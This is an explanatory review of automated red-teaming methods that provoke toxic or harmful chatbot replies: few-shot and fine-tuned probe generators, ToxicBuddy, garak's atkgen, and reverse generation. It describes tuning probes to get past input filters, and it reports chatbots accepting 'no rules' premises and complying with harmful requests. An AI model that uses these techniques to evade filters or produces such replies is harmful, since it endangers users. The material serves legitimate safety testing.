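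They concluded that questions and certain topics were more likely to provoke toxic replies. But they had counted only the failures, and the conclusion also requires knowing how common questions were among all the non-toxic comments. By Bayes' rule,

P(toxic reply | question) = P(question | toxic reply) × P(toxic reply) / P(question)

Suppose that 40% of the failures were questions. If questions made up 20% of all non-toxic comments, a question would be twice as likely as the average comment to draw a toxic reply, but if they made up 40%, it would be no more likely. The paper does not report what share of all non-toxic comments were questions. The topics have the same problem, since any sample of comments from a political board will contain a lot of politics.

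Some better evidence supports both claims. Of the four Reddit forums, politics had the highest rate of toxic replies from both chatbots, whether or not the comment was toxic. ToxicBuddy also provoked TwitterBot more often when its probes had to begin with three-word openings common among that chatbot's failures. Several of these openings began "why" questions.

The researchers turned BlenderBot-small's failures into embedding vectors and sorted them into 100 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. Clusters with less toxic comments tended to have more toxic replies. The researchers suggest that chatbots could respond more toxically to less toxic input, but this conflicts with the rates above and with the average scores for whole datasets. On average, /pol/ had both the most toxic comments and the most toxic replies, and the movies forum had the least toxic of both.

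Selecting only failures could explain the conflict. Every reply in the clusters had already scored at least 0.5, so a cluster's average reply score measures how severe its failures were, not how common they were. In an invented example, a chatbot replies to 100 mild comments and 100 harsher ones that still count as non-toxic. One mild comment draws a reply that scores 0.9, ten harsher comments draw replies that score 0.6, and all other replies score 0.1. Across all replies, the average is about 0.11 for the mild comments and 0.15 for the harsher ones. Among the failures alone, the order reverses, with averages of 0.9 for the mild comments and 0.6 for the harsher ones.

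Keeping only the failures does not always reverse the relationship between the two scores. If the scores followed a bivariate normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve) with a positive correlation, this selection would weaken the correlation without changing its direction. The cluster pattern may therefore be a real finding about severity, but it is not evidence that mild comments fail more often. In a later result that does fit the paper's claim, ToxicBuddy provoked TwitterBot more often after training on the mildest quarter of that chatbot's clusters than after training on all of them, although its probes also became more alike. A direct test would cluster all the non-toxic comments, including those that drew civil replies, and compare the share of toxic replies in each cluster.

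### The effect of toxicity and category

Zhang and colleagues avoided this selection problem by testing contexts whether or not they provoked toxic replies. They took 38,472 messages that crowdworkers had written for BAD, treated each as a separate conversation, and measured its induction success rate with BlenderBot, DialoGPT and a third chatbot, Plato2. The versions they tested were similar in size (314 to 365 million parameters).

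Perspective scored each message for toxicity and for six categories: identity attack, insult, profanity, threat, sexually explicit and flirtation. If any category score reached 0.5, the message went into the highest-scoring category. Otherwise, a second classifier assigned it to drugs, politics, religion, medical, "not safe for work" or none.

The induction success rate generally rose with the toxicity of the message, but it also depended on the category. Insults were more toxic than threats on average, yet they had a lower success rate with all three chatbots. From sample replies, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the chatbots tended to deny or accept an insult and seldom fought back. The chatbots were more likely to go along with a violent suggestion, as in the earlier example about poking people with sticks.

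The ranking of the categories by success rate also depended on the chatbot. Sexually explicit messages succeeded much more often than threats with BlenderBot and Plato2, but about equally often with DialoGPT. A tester who finds one chatbot's weakest topics therefore can't assume that another chatbot has the same ones.

About 37% of the messages (14,302) drew unsafe replies at least half the time from all three chatbots. That is far above the rates for 4chan comments, but the two studies are not directly comparable, because the crowdworkers wrote their messages to provoke chatbots and Zhang and colleagues used a broader definition of an unsafe reply.

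The classifiers could account for part of the link between toxic messages and unsafe replies. Because the BAD classifier takes context into account, a toxic message might lead it to flag a harmless reply. The messages also differed in many ways besides toxicity and category. A more direct method is to change part of an input and see whether the reply changes. Goethals and colleagues use such counterfactuals to trace a toxic output to particular parts of the prompt.

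### Rates for current assistants

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure toxic replies from newer models, but none repeats the 4chan and Reddit test. The closest is *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, which compares toxic and non-toxic prompts from a benchmark called DecodingTrust. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a toxicity rate of 2.6% on non-toxic prompts and 62.8% on toxic ones, while Mistral 7B Instruct had rates of 4.7% and 79.3%. The versions of these models without instruction training had rates of 20–22% on non-toxic prompts and about 99% on toxic ones. Instruction training therefore appears to have reduced toxicity by a much larger proportion on non-toxic prompts.

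These percentages are probably the share of prompts that drew a toxic output. The paper defines them as average toxicity scores, which can't be right, because the Llama model's average of 62.8% would then exceed its expected maximum of 0.56. Many of the prompts were unfinished sentences, some full of profanity, and a model that continues a profane sentence will often produce more profanity. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current assistants.

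Goethals and colleagues found a much lower rate for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It gave toxic responses to 0.6% of a sample from RealToxicityPrompts that mixed neutral prompts with ones known to draw toxic text. In the 2022 test, DialoGPT's rate would have been about 0.7% on an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic openings. The mixtures and classifiers differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest a dramatic improvement.

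Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is closer to the forum comments because it answers people in public threads. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a million posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. The Detoxify classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Three annotators read all 366 and found that Grok had seldom been toxic unprompted. The flagged replies tended to occur when users had asked Grok to play a character or when it had copied their hostile or profane tone.

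Migliarini and colleagues treat the 0.09% rate as a lower bound because X may have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected the data. However, the largest group of flagged replies was for obscene language, and users had asked for some of that swearing. As with the /pol/ failures, the annotators read only flagged replies, so their review can't be used to calculate how often a hostile message or a request for a persona leads to a toxic reply.

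Private conversations had higher rates of flagged replies. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude that users had shared through public links. Detoxify flagged 1.6% of the chatbots' replies, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 3.2%. Claude had the highest rate according to Detoxify (6.4%), while Grok had the highest according to OpenAI's service (6.3%), although the data include only 946 conversations with Claude.

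On every platform, conversations with more toxic users also had more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Yan and colleagues conclude that toxic users elicit toxic replies. But their test compares averages over whole conversations, so it does not show who became toxic first. A user who asks for help with a violent story could also raise both scores without being hostile to anyone.

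The two results for Grok show how much the method affects the rate. Detoxify flagged 3.7% of Grok's replies in the shared conversations, about forty times the rate on X. Yan and colleagues counted any score above 0.1 as toxic, whereas Migliarini and colleagues used the classifier's default thresholds. The settings also differed. People may write differently in public, and they choose which private conversations to share. In 2022, between 1% and 4% of replies to Reddit comments were toxic, which overlaps with the figures from *ShareChat*. Because the studies didn't use the same inputs and classifier, the overlap isn't evidence that chatbots have failed to improve.

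Companies can test models on their own users' conversations, but they do not always publish typical rates of toxic replies. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks, sets of long conversations representative of its production data, because its models were doing too well on older tests. OpenAI reported that an October 2025 version of GPT-5 produced disallowed output in about 29% of the benchmark conversations on harassment and threats and 15% of those on non-violent hate. It built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and in its report on GPT-5.5 Instant, it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

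OpenAI tested a more recent system, GPT Live, on both artificial adversarial scenarios and scenarios that reflect real users' behaviour. The artificial scenarios include rare cases that real traffic may underrepresent, but OpenAI cautions that good scores on them may not carry over to real use.

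## Generating probes by prompting and fine-tuning

Once a tester has a baseline, the easiest ways to get new probes from a language model are to prompt it or to fine-tune it on inputs that have already drawn toxic replies. In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared these approaches on a chatbot, Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. They generated the probes with Gopher, the same 280-billion-parameter model without the chatbot's instructions.

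### Zero-shot, few-shot and supervised generation

Zero-shot generation needs no examples. Gopher was trained only to continue text, so the researchers gave it the line "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by the number 1, which a question would naturally follow. They sampled each token from the smallest set whose probabilities added up to 95%, cut the text after its first question mark, and discarded duplicates and anything without a question mark. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. The prompt doesn't mention toxicity, so most of the questions are ordinary, about work, school, family, romance and hobbies. To test for something else, the researchers reworded the prompt, which typically took a few minutes of trial and error.

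Stochastic few-shot generation adds five of the zero-shot questions to the list as items 1 to 5 and has the model write the next item. A program draws a new set of five each time, and the probability of drawing a question is proportional to

exp(r / T)

where r is the classifier's probability that the reply to that question was offensive. T, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores, and the researchers set it to 0.1. For two questions with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the ratio of the probabilities is

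exp(0.9 / 0.1) / exp(0.5 / 0.1) = e⁹ / e⁵ = e⁴ ≈ 55

If the pool held only these two, the program would draw the first one 98% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it would be only about 1.5 times as likely to draw the first as the second.

The preference has to be this strong because offensive replies are rare. Only 18,444 of the zero-shot questions, or 3.7%, drew one. If those questions each scored 0.9 and all the others scored 0.05, they would make up only about 8% of the examples sampled at a temperature of 1, but more than 99% at a temperature of 0.1.

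Supervised generation changes the model instead of the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on 90% of the questions that had drawn offensive replies, about 16,600, and kept the rest for validation. Training raised the total log-probability that the model assigned to these questions. They stopped after one pass through the data, about 260 updates of 64 questions each, to keep the generated questions diverse and avoid overfitting. Even so, they had to split the model across 128 cores on Google's TPU chips, whereas few-shot generation needs only a longer prompt.

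### Difficulty and diversity

The table compares the three methods with the 2,598 questions in BAD that open a conversation. It also includes a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, which the researchers tried using to generate questions for the same chatbot with less compute. A lower Self-BLEU means more diverse questions.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
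|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher 280B, zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Gopher 280B, few-shot (T = 0.1) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Gopher 280B, fine-tuned | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Gopher 7B, zero-shot | 4.3% | 4.8% | 32.5 |
| Gopher 7B, few-shot (T = 0.1) | 9.8% | 16.0% | 33.0 |
| Gopher 7B, few-shot (T = 0.001) | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

Few-shot generation doubled the rate of offensive replies with little loss of diversity. Fine-tuning raised the rate by one more percentage point, which could be chance with 2,598 questions per method, and made the questions noticeably more alike. Fine-tuning therefore seems a poor tradeoff on its own. The researchers also used the fine-tuned model as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which raised the rate above 40% but made the questions far less diverse.

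Nearly all the examples had drawn offensive replies, but the new questions generated from them did so only 7.7% of the time. This gap can arise because the chatbot had answered each example only once. A question that draws an offensive reply one time in twenty will enter the pool of successes if it happens to draw one during the test, and imitations of it will usually fail.

The crowdworkers' questions drew more offensive replies than those the 280B model generated with its three methods, but largely because more of the crowdworkers' questions were offensive. For inoffensive questions alone, the rate of offensive replies, calculated from the paper's breakdown by question offensiveness, is 3.2% for zero-shot generation (3.1 / 97.7), 5.6% for few-shot generation (5.2 / 92.9) and 4.8% for the crowdworkers' questions in BAD (3.1 / 64.4). On these questions, the few-shot method did about as well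 as crowdworkers who were trying to provoke chatbots.

The smaller generator did surprisingly well, drawing offensive replies at higher rates than the large one and asking more varied questions, as measured by lower Self-BLEU. Some of that variety may come from odd wording, which also lowers Self-BLEU. The questions that Perez and colleagues print from this model include "Is Your Name His or Her Real name?". Lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the model's success rate above that of the crowdworkers. It also raised the share of offensive questions from 16% to 36%, so much of the gain probably came from cruder questions.

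Few-shot prompting can also produce tests for bias. The researchers had Gopher extend a list of 31 protected groups to 10,000 names. They also turned 20 offensive BAD questions into templates and had Gopher write 100,000 more. Filling the same templates with different groups showed how the chatbot's replies changed when only the group changed. The most effective templates drew offensive replies more than half the time. On average, the chatbot's replies were harsher about majority groups such as white men, which the researchers attribute to the wording of the chatbot's instructions. People still have to check such lists, because Gopher's included entries that aren't protected groups, such as gnomes and people who like brunch.

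### Turning failures into diagnoses

Perez and colleagues grouped the 18,444 failures because it was hard to learn much from them individually. They represented each question by the average of its words' embedding vectors and sorted the questions into 100 clusters with k-means. One cluster contained hypothetical questions about what the chatbot would do without rules or consequences, and the chatbot went along with the premise. Other clusters contained questions about embarrassing moments or personal favourites, which drew vulgar or sexual replies. The researchers concluded that the chatbot's training data or instructions needed more examples of a speaker who rejects a premise or declines to answer.

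They also ranked the noun phrases in the replies by how often replies containing them counted as offensive. For "an idiot" the figure was 82%. Another phrase led them to a joke about dyslexic people that appears 546 times in Gopher's training text. A developer could remove the joke before training the next model. They also suggest blocking flagged phrases, but this would block some inoffensive replies too. The phrase "this joke" made the list even though more than half of the replies containing it were inoffensive.

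Like the 4chan clusters in *Why So Toxic?*, these contain only failures. To compare failure rates, the researchers would have had to assign the other 481,556 questions to the same clusters. A developer could also test a diagnosis by changing the chatbot's instructions and asking it the same questions again.

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), which proposes red teaming that doesn't start with a ready-made classifier, raises the more basic objection that finding more failures has limited value if a classifier can already recognise them, since the developer could use it to filter the training data or the chatbot's replies. The objection is fair if the test produces only a long list of offensive replies. But filtering would not have shown the developer that hypothetical questions were a weak point, or where the joke came from. Testers can also have people check what the classifier flags,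 which is impractical for a filter that must act before a user sees the reply.

### ToxicBuddy

Gopher's questions could themselves be offensive. *Why So Toxic?* built a generator, ToxicBuddy, to write only non-toxic probes that draw toxic replies, and trained it on real comments instead of a model's own questions. It collected one set of non-toxic /pol/ comments that had drawn toxic replies from BlenderBot-small and another set that had drawn them from TwitterBot. It then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on each set to write similar comments, and sampled 3,000 probes from each copy.

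The first test used the chatbots that had supplied the training comments. A non-toxic probe drew a toxic reply in 2.70% of all probe-and-reply pairs on BlenderBot-small and 23.47% on TwitterBot. The paper takes these results as evidence that the attack works, but the raw comments already provoked some toxic replies, at the rates shown in the table. The denominator in the right-hand column is the number of non-toxic inputs, as in the earlier analysis of the forum comments.

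| Chatbot | Inputs | Non-toxic-to-toxic share of all pairs | Toxic replies to non-toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-small | Raw /pol/ comments | 5.21% | 7.3% |
| BlenderBot-small | ToxicBuddy | 2.70% | 2.8% |
| TwitterBot | Raw /pol/ comments | 2.68% | 3.7% |
| TwitterBot | ToxicBuddy | 23.47% | 25.4% |

Compared with random non-toxic comments from the board, ToxicBuddy's non-toxic probes drew toxic replies almost seven times as often from TwitterBot but less than half as often from BlenderBot-small.

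The comparison appears to be fair. Both sets of inputs went to the same chatbots as single messages, the chatbots used the same beam search, and Perspective scored everything with the same threshold. The paper also reports the two results side by side. ToxicBuddy's sample was much smaller, but with 3,000 probes the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, too little to explain the gap. The raw comments had 5 to 20 words. The paper sets no such limit for the generated ones, but a model trained on those comments should mostly write comments of similar length.

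*Why So Toxic?* suggests that BlenderBot-small is very sensitive to its input, so any small change to a comment makes the attack fail. This fits the researchers' earlier suggestion that rare names in generic questions had confused this chatbot. Their sampling method could have contributed to the failures by excluding the least probable tokens, which often include rare names. More generally, a generator can learn only what its training examples have in common. TwitterBot seems to have had a systematic weakness, such as answering certain "why" questions with hostility, while many of BlenderBot-small's toxic replies may have depended on details that GPT-2 did not reproduce.

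The researchers tried two ways to improve the TwitterBot version. One forced each probe to begin with one of the 30 most common three-word sequences (trigrams) in the comments that had worked. The other sorted those comments into 100 clusters and trained only on the 25 whose replies had the highest average toxicity. They then sent the probes to three chatbots not used in training. The table gives the share of all pairs in which a non-toxic probe drew a toxic reply.

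| Probes | TwitterBot (seen) | BlenderBot-medium | BlenderBot-large | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicBuddy | 23.47% | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |
| With trigram openings | 32.60% | 3.97% | 9.90% | 10.70% |
| Trained on 25 clusters | 37.67% | 4.03% | 10.57% | 10.43% |
| BAD test messages | not reported | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |

Both changes helped, although the gains on BlenderBot-medium are small enough to be due to chance. They also made the probes more alike, raising Self-BLEU on two-word sequences from 0.41 to 0.62 with the trigram openings and to 0.52 with the selected clusters. Two-word openings instead lowered the rate on TwitterBot to 19.57%.

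The probes transferred, but at a much lower rate, so most of what the generator had learned was specific to TwitterBot. The paper does not report how often raw /pol/ comments drew toxic replies from the three new chatbots, which is the comparison a reader would most want after the BlenderBot-small result.

The comparison with BAD favours ToxicBuddy because it counts only non-toxic messages that get toxic replies, so a toxic message can't count however badly the chatbot replies. The BAD messages had an average toxicity score of 0.42, against 0.22 for ToxicBuddy's probes, so many of them probably could not count. Measuring the average toxicity of the replies avoids this problem. On that measure, the BAD messages provoked both BlenderBots slightly more than the basic version of ToxicBuddy did (0.152 against 0.142 for the medium version, and 0.206 against 0.180 for the large one). ToxicBuddy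 scored higher only on DialoGPT (0.182 against 0.135). All these chatbots are long out of date, but the same flaw could affect any benchmark that compares harmless-looking probes with openly hostile ones.

### The toxicity generator in garak

A tool of the same kind is still in use. garak is an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, and NVIDIA and a community of volunteers maintain it. One of its modules, atkgen, includes a fine-tuned GPT-2 that tries to provoke toxic replies. (The program calls the whole test a probe, not each input.)

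*Responsive auto-prompt*, from garak, describes a generator built from conversations in which people had tried to make Anthropic's models misbehave. The developers ran an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier over the models' replies, kept the conversations with a toxic reply, and extracted what the person had written before it. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce each of these messages from the model's previous reply, or from nothing if the message opened the conversation. Unlike ToxicBuddy, which writes isolated comments, this generator can respond to what the target model has just written.

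By default, garak holds five conversations and calls the target model up to five times in each. It runs the GPT-2 generator on an ordinary processor and keeps only the first sentence of each output, so the test needs little compute. The classifier that selected the training conversations also scores the target model's replies. The documentation presents this as an advantage because the same definition of toxicity applies to both generation and scoring. But the classifier's errors also affect both. If it misses veiled insults, the generator won't have been trained to provoke them, and any that do occur won't be scored as toxic.

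AVID (2026), a public database of failures in AI systems, records a run of this test on Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 in which 23 of 25 replies passed. In other AVID reports, 24 of 25 replies passed for Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501, and all 25 passed for Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct. These samples are too small to rank the models. Even if the 25 replies were independent, two failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. A model that replied toxically to one such message in a hundred would have a 78% chance of a perfect score.

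The generator is also far weaker than the models it now tests. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and this copy was trained on messages that worked on older chatbots. Although a low score still reveals a problem, a perfect score is weak evidence that a current model would respond safely to a capable attacker. Users can change the settings to run more conversations or load another generator.

### When cheap methods are enough

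Zero-shot generation is a sensible first test for almost any chatbot, because it needs no examples and no access to the target model's weights. Few-shot generation or fine-tuning can then improve on it only if the first round finds enough failures to imitate. Detoxify flagged 0.09% of Grok's public replies, the lowest of the recent rates described earlier for deployed chatbots. At that rate, half a million questions would still yield about 450 examples.

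At much lower rates of toxic replies, most of the replies that the classifier flags are false alarms. Suppose that a chatbot gives one toxic reply in 100,000 and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Half a million questions would produce about 5 toxic replies and 500 false alarms. Someone would have to read all the flagged replies and remove the false alarms before training the generator, which would leave only about five examples.

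Even a first round that finds no failures helps estimate how often the chatbot fails. If none of 500,000 independently sampled questions gets a toxic reply, and the classifier misses nothing, the true rate is probably below 6 in a million (at 95% confidence). Perez and colleagues point out that such a result applies only to the kind of questions tested. Their generator mostly produced questions about everyday life, so 500,000 non-toxic replies would not have shown how the chatbot handled an argument about immigration.

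Testers can also check for the problems that appeared in these experiments. Comparing the probes with the baseline would have exposed ToxicBuddy's poor result on BlenderBot-small. Testers can track the share of probes that are themselves toxic, since a rising success rate may only mean that the probes have become ruder. They can also read a few dozen successful probes together to see whether the generator keeps repeating one opening that works.

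## Generating probes backwards from a toxic reply

Reverse generation starts from a toxic reply that a chatbot has already given, whereas the generators described so far start by writing an input. A language model takes the reply and writes a message that could have come before it. The tester then sends this message to the target model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Say What I Want*, built an early version of this method for a small chatbot trained on Twitter conversations. They sent the chatbot 160,000 tweets, recorded its replies, and trained a second model to predict each tweet from the reply. They then tuned this model by reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when the chatbot's actual reply was closer to the intended one. The method worked much better when the intended replies came from the chatbot itself than when people had written them. Liu and colleagues attribute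 this to the chatbot giving similar bland replies to many different inputs, which made most specific sentences impossible to elicit.

A tester should therefore start from replies a chatbot really gives. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2022 with replies from BlenderBot, DialoGPT and Plato2.

### Predicting the context from the reply

DialoGPT normally predicts a reply from its context. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on pairs in the opposite order, with the reply first. For a reply r and a context c of N tokens, training minimises the loss

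L = −(1/N) Σ log P(cₜ | r, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the N tokens of the context. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to each token of the real context, given the reply and the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.1 it would be 2.3.

For their main experiments, they trained the model on messages from BAD that had drawn unsafe replies at least half the time from all three chatbots. The model could then learn both what provocative messages look like and how a message relates to its reply.

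Zhang and colleagues argue that varied replies lead to varied contexts. A reverse generator starts each probe from a different reply, while a direct generator always starts from the same token. In theory, though, perfect versions of the two generators would produce the same mix of contexts, because averaging P(c | r) over all replies in their usual proportions gives P(c).

Testers often exclude improbable tokens when sampling from a generator. Suppose "doctor" has a 0.5% chance of being the next word in a direct generator's probe. Sampling only from the tokens that make up the top 90% of the probability could exclude it every time. In a generator working backwards from a reply about pills, the same word might have a 20% chance and would remain available. A tester can also choose the replies to steer the generator towards subjects it would otherwise rarely cover.

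### Controlling the subject

Medical contexts were rare in BAD. When Zhang and colleagues gave the reverse model replies of all kinds, 0.3% of the contexts it generated were medical. Giving it only replies to medical contexts raised the share to 5%.

Appending the name of the desired category to the reply, in square brackets, further raised the share of generated contexts that were medical, to 19%. During fine-tuning, the model had learned to associate these labels with the contexts that followed.

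The alternative was a soft prompt, a set of ten vectors that replace words and whose values the model learns in training. With soft prompts, 8–10% of the generated contexts were medical when Zhang and colleagues trained the vectors together with the model, and 3% were when they fine-tuned the model first and then trained only the vectors. The training set had fewer than 100 medical contexts. They suggest that this was too few to learn a soft prompt from scratch, whereas a written label already had a meaning the model could use.

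Even with the label, four out of five contexts belonged to other categories. The tester still has to generate extra contexts and sort them with a classifier, but needs only about a quarter as many as without the label to find the same number of medical ones.

### Lowering toxicity and raising success

To produce mild probes that get past filters on users' messages but still draw toxic replies, Zhang and colleagues combine the probabilities from three language models each time they choose a word:

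- Pθ comes from the reverse model, which has read the reply and the context so far.
- Pγ comes from a second reverse model, trained only on contexts that Perspective API scored above 0.5 for toxicity.
- Pφ comes from a plain language model, which has read the context so far but not the reply.

The probability of choosing a word w is then proportional to

Pθ(w) × (Pθ(w) / Pγ(w))^α × (Pθ(w) / Pφ(w))^β

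The tester chooses α and β, and setting both to zero gives the ordinary reverse model. The first ratio is small for words that are more likely under the toxic model, so a higher α makes the context milder.

The second ratio is meant to raise the success rate. Multiplied over all the words of a context, it becomes P(c | r) / P(c). Bayes' rule says that

P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / P(c)

and dividing both sides by P(r) gives

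P(c | r) / P(c) = P(r | c) / P(r)

The reply is fixed, so P(r) is the same for every context, and a higher ratio means that the context makes this reply more likely. Without the division by P(c), the reverse model would also give high scores to messages simply because they are common, including ones that could precede almost any reply. In practice, the method follows Bayes' rule only approximately, because the program rescales the probabilities at every word so that they add up to 1.

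In an invented example, the reverse model has begun a sentence and assigns some probability to an insult as the next word, some to "neighbours", and the rest to the other words in its vocabulary.

| Model | Insult | "neighbours" |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse model (Pθ) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Toxic reverse model (Pγ) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Plain language model (Pφ) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With α = β = 2, the two words receive these weights:

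insult: 0.30 × (0.30 / 0.60)² × (0.30 / 0.10)² = 0.30 × 0.25 × 9 = 0.675

"neighbours": 0.20 × (0.20 / 0.20)² × (0.20 / 0.10)² = 0.20 × 1 × 4 = 0.80

If the program had to choose between these two, α and β together would lower the insult's chance from 60% under the ordinary reverse model to 46%. Using β alone would raise it to 77%, because the insult fits the toxic reply well, while using α alone would lower it to 27%.

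The measurements that Zhang and colleagues made on contexts generated from the BAD test set show the same pattern.

| Setting | Toxicity of the context | Induction success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 0 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 26.3 |
| α = 2, β = 0 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 37.9 |
| α = 0, β = 2 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 30.6 |
| α = 2, β = 2 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 43.0 |

Using both controls made the contexts milder and more effective, but less natural, with perplexity rising from 26 to 43. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, here GPT-2 Large. It equals e raised to the average loss per token, so a value of 26 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 26 equally likely tokens. The rise to 43 reduces the typical probability of a token from 3.8% to 2.3%, which makes a ten-token message more than a hundred times less probable.

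Zhang and colleagues consider the rise in perplexity acceptable. Some of it may be harmless, since an ordinary sentence on an unusual subject also has high perplexity. But they relied on automatic measures and did not ask people whether the messages sounded natural. A defender could also use perplexity to detect odd messages, which would partly cancel the benefit of making them milder.

Most of the loss in fluency came from the toxicity control, but that control had almost no effect on success. A tester who mainly wants to get past a filter might therefore prefer α = 2 and β = 0. The contexts would then score 0.24 for toxicity and still succeed 62% of the time. These figures are averages over whole sets, so they do not show how many contexts are both non-toxic and successful.

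The toxicity figures also depend on Perspective, which both selected the toxic model's training data and scored the final contexts. People would need to read a sample of the low-scoring contexts to find out how many contain hostile wording that Perspective misses.

### Comparison with direct generation

Zhang and colleagues also trained a direct generator, which writes contexts from a start token without seeing a reply, and generated the same number of contexts with it as with the reverse model. They switched off all the controls on the reverse model to keep the comparison fair. The direct generator works similarly to the fine-tuned Gopher model of Perez and colleagues, so the results are weak evidence about zero-shot or few-shot prompting.

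| Source of contexts | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Distinct-4 (higher is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (BAD) | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Reverse generation | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Direct generation | 0.29 | 0.66 |

Reverse generation came closer to the crowdworkers' variety on both measures and covered more new subjects. Zhang and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases with the highest success rates in each set of contexts. The reverse generation list had 53 phrases that were absent from the BAD list, and the direct generation list had 16.

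They made similar lists for the chatbots' replies, where reverse generation had a less consistent advantage. It led to 39 new phrases from BlenderBot, compared with 22 for direct generation, and 42 from Plato2, compared with 29. For DialoGPT, the two methods were almost equal, at 37 and 36.

In another test, the researchers trained both generators only on contexts that attack people's identity. They then gave the reverse model replies to other kinds of contexts, and it wrote contexts in more categories than the direct generator did. This is useful, but the replies gave the reverse model information about those categories that the direct generator never had. A tester who wants probes on a new subject first needs some replies on that subject, either from an earlier test or written by hand.

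The method can also start from little data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reverse model on 128 random pairs from BAD. The contexts in these pairs had an average success rate of only 0.25. The model generated three new contexts for each reply, 384 in all, and the researchers measured their success rates on the large version of DialoGPT. They added those with a rate of at least 0.3 to the original pairs and trained a new reverse model. After repeating these steps three times, they had more than 1,000 contexts with an average success rate close to 0.5.

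The first set of generated contexts averaged 0.26, so reverse generation alone barely improved on the examples. The later gains depended on selection. The final average appears to describe contexts that passed the filter, and any set selected that way must average at least 0.3, even if the generator is poor. Some contexts will also have passed by luck, since ten replies give only a rough estimate. Generating new replies to the final 1,000 contexts would give a fairer estimate of their success.

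### From one toxic reply to toxic replies in general

The decoding rule raises the probability of one particular reply, but the induction success rate covers every unsafe reply the chatbot might give. Zhang and colleagues "suppose" that making the one reply more likely also raises the success rate. Any particular reply of a dozen words is so improbable that it hardly affects the total. If a context raised its probability from one in a billion to one in a million, testers would not notice unless other unsafe replies also became more likely.

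Whether they do depends on the reply. In an invented example, 1% of all contexts are provocative, meaning that they often draw toxic replies. Suppose that a short expression of agreement follows 3% of the provocative contexts and 2% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the share of provocative contexts among those that precede the agreement is

(0.03 × 0.01) / (0.03 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

which is hardly better than picking contexts at random. Now suppose that a specific threat follows 0.1% of the provocative contexts and 0.001% of the others. The same calculation gives about 50%. Working backwards is therefore much more informative from the threat, even though the threat is far rarer.

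Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a chatbot that says it agrees with an insult to old people. That reply is unsafe only because of the message before it. A reverse model could generate a harmless opinion as that message, and the same reply would then be safe. Training the model on provocative messages makes this less likely, but the argument from Bayes' rule relies on the reply being unsafe in every context.

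The ablation offers some support for the assumption. Raising β from 0 to 2 increased the average success rate by 0.10, whether or not the toxicity control was on. Raising β also made the contexts more toxic, but this can't fully explain the gain, because with both controls on, the contexts were less toxic than those from the ordinary reverse model and still succeeded more often.

The choice of reply may still matter less than the name "reverse generation" suggests. Zhang and colleagues built BAD+, their larger set of probes, from random replies to provocative contexts, and their classifiers rated about a quarter of such replies safe. About half of the contexts that the model wrote from this mixture still drew unsafe replies at least half the time from all three chatbots. Some of that success probably came from training the model on provocative messages. Giving the same model only safe replies,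 and then only unsafe ones, would separate the effect of the reply from the effect of the training.

### Reverse generation on instruction-tuned models

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They first trained a reverse model, much as Zhang and colleagues did. They took messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sent them to Llama, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict each message from Llama's reply.

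They then refined the reverse model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. For a given target reply y, the reverse model wrote several prompts. They calculated p(y | x), the probability that Llama would give that reply to each prompt x, and counted the prompt with the higher probability as the better one. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate this probability from their reverse model and a plain language model. Measuring it on the target model is more accurate but requires access to the target's token probabilities.

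Li and colleagues tried the method on exact strings such as threats, and on harmful requests that a model should refuse. They also tried it on two broader behaviours, repeating common misconceptions and writing as though the model had symptoms described in a manual of mental disorders. They allowed 25 prompts for each goal.

| Goal | Reverse model alone | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact harmful string | 2.6% | 98.8% |
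| Comply with a harmful request | 42% | 98% |
| Write as though it had a symptom | 75.5% | 80.6% |
| Repeat a misconception | 81.7% | 83.7% |

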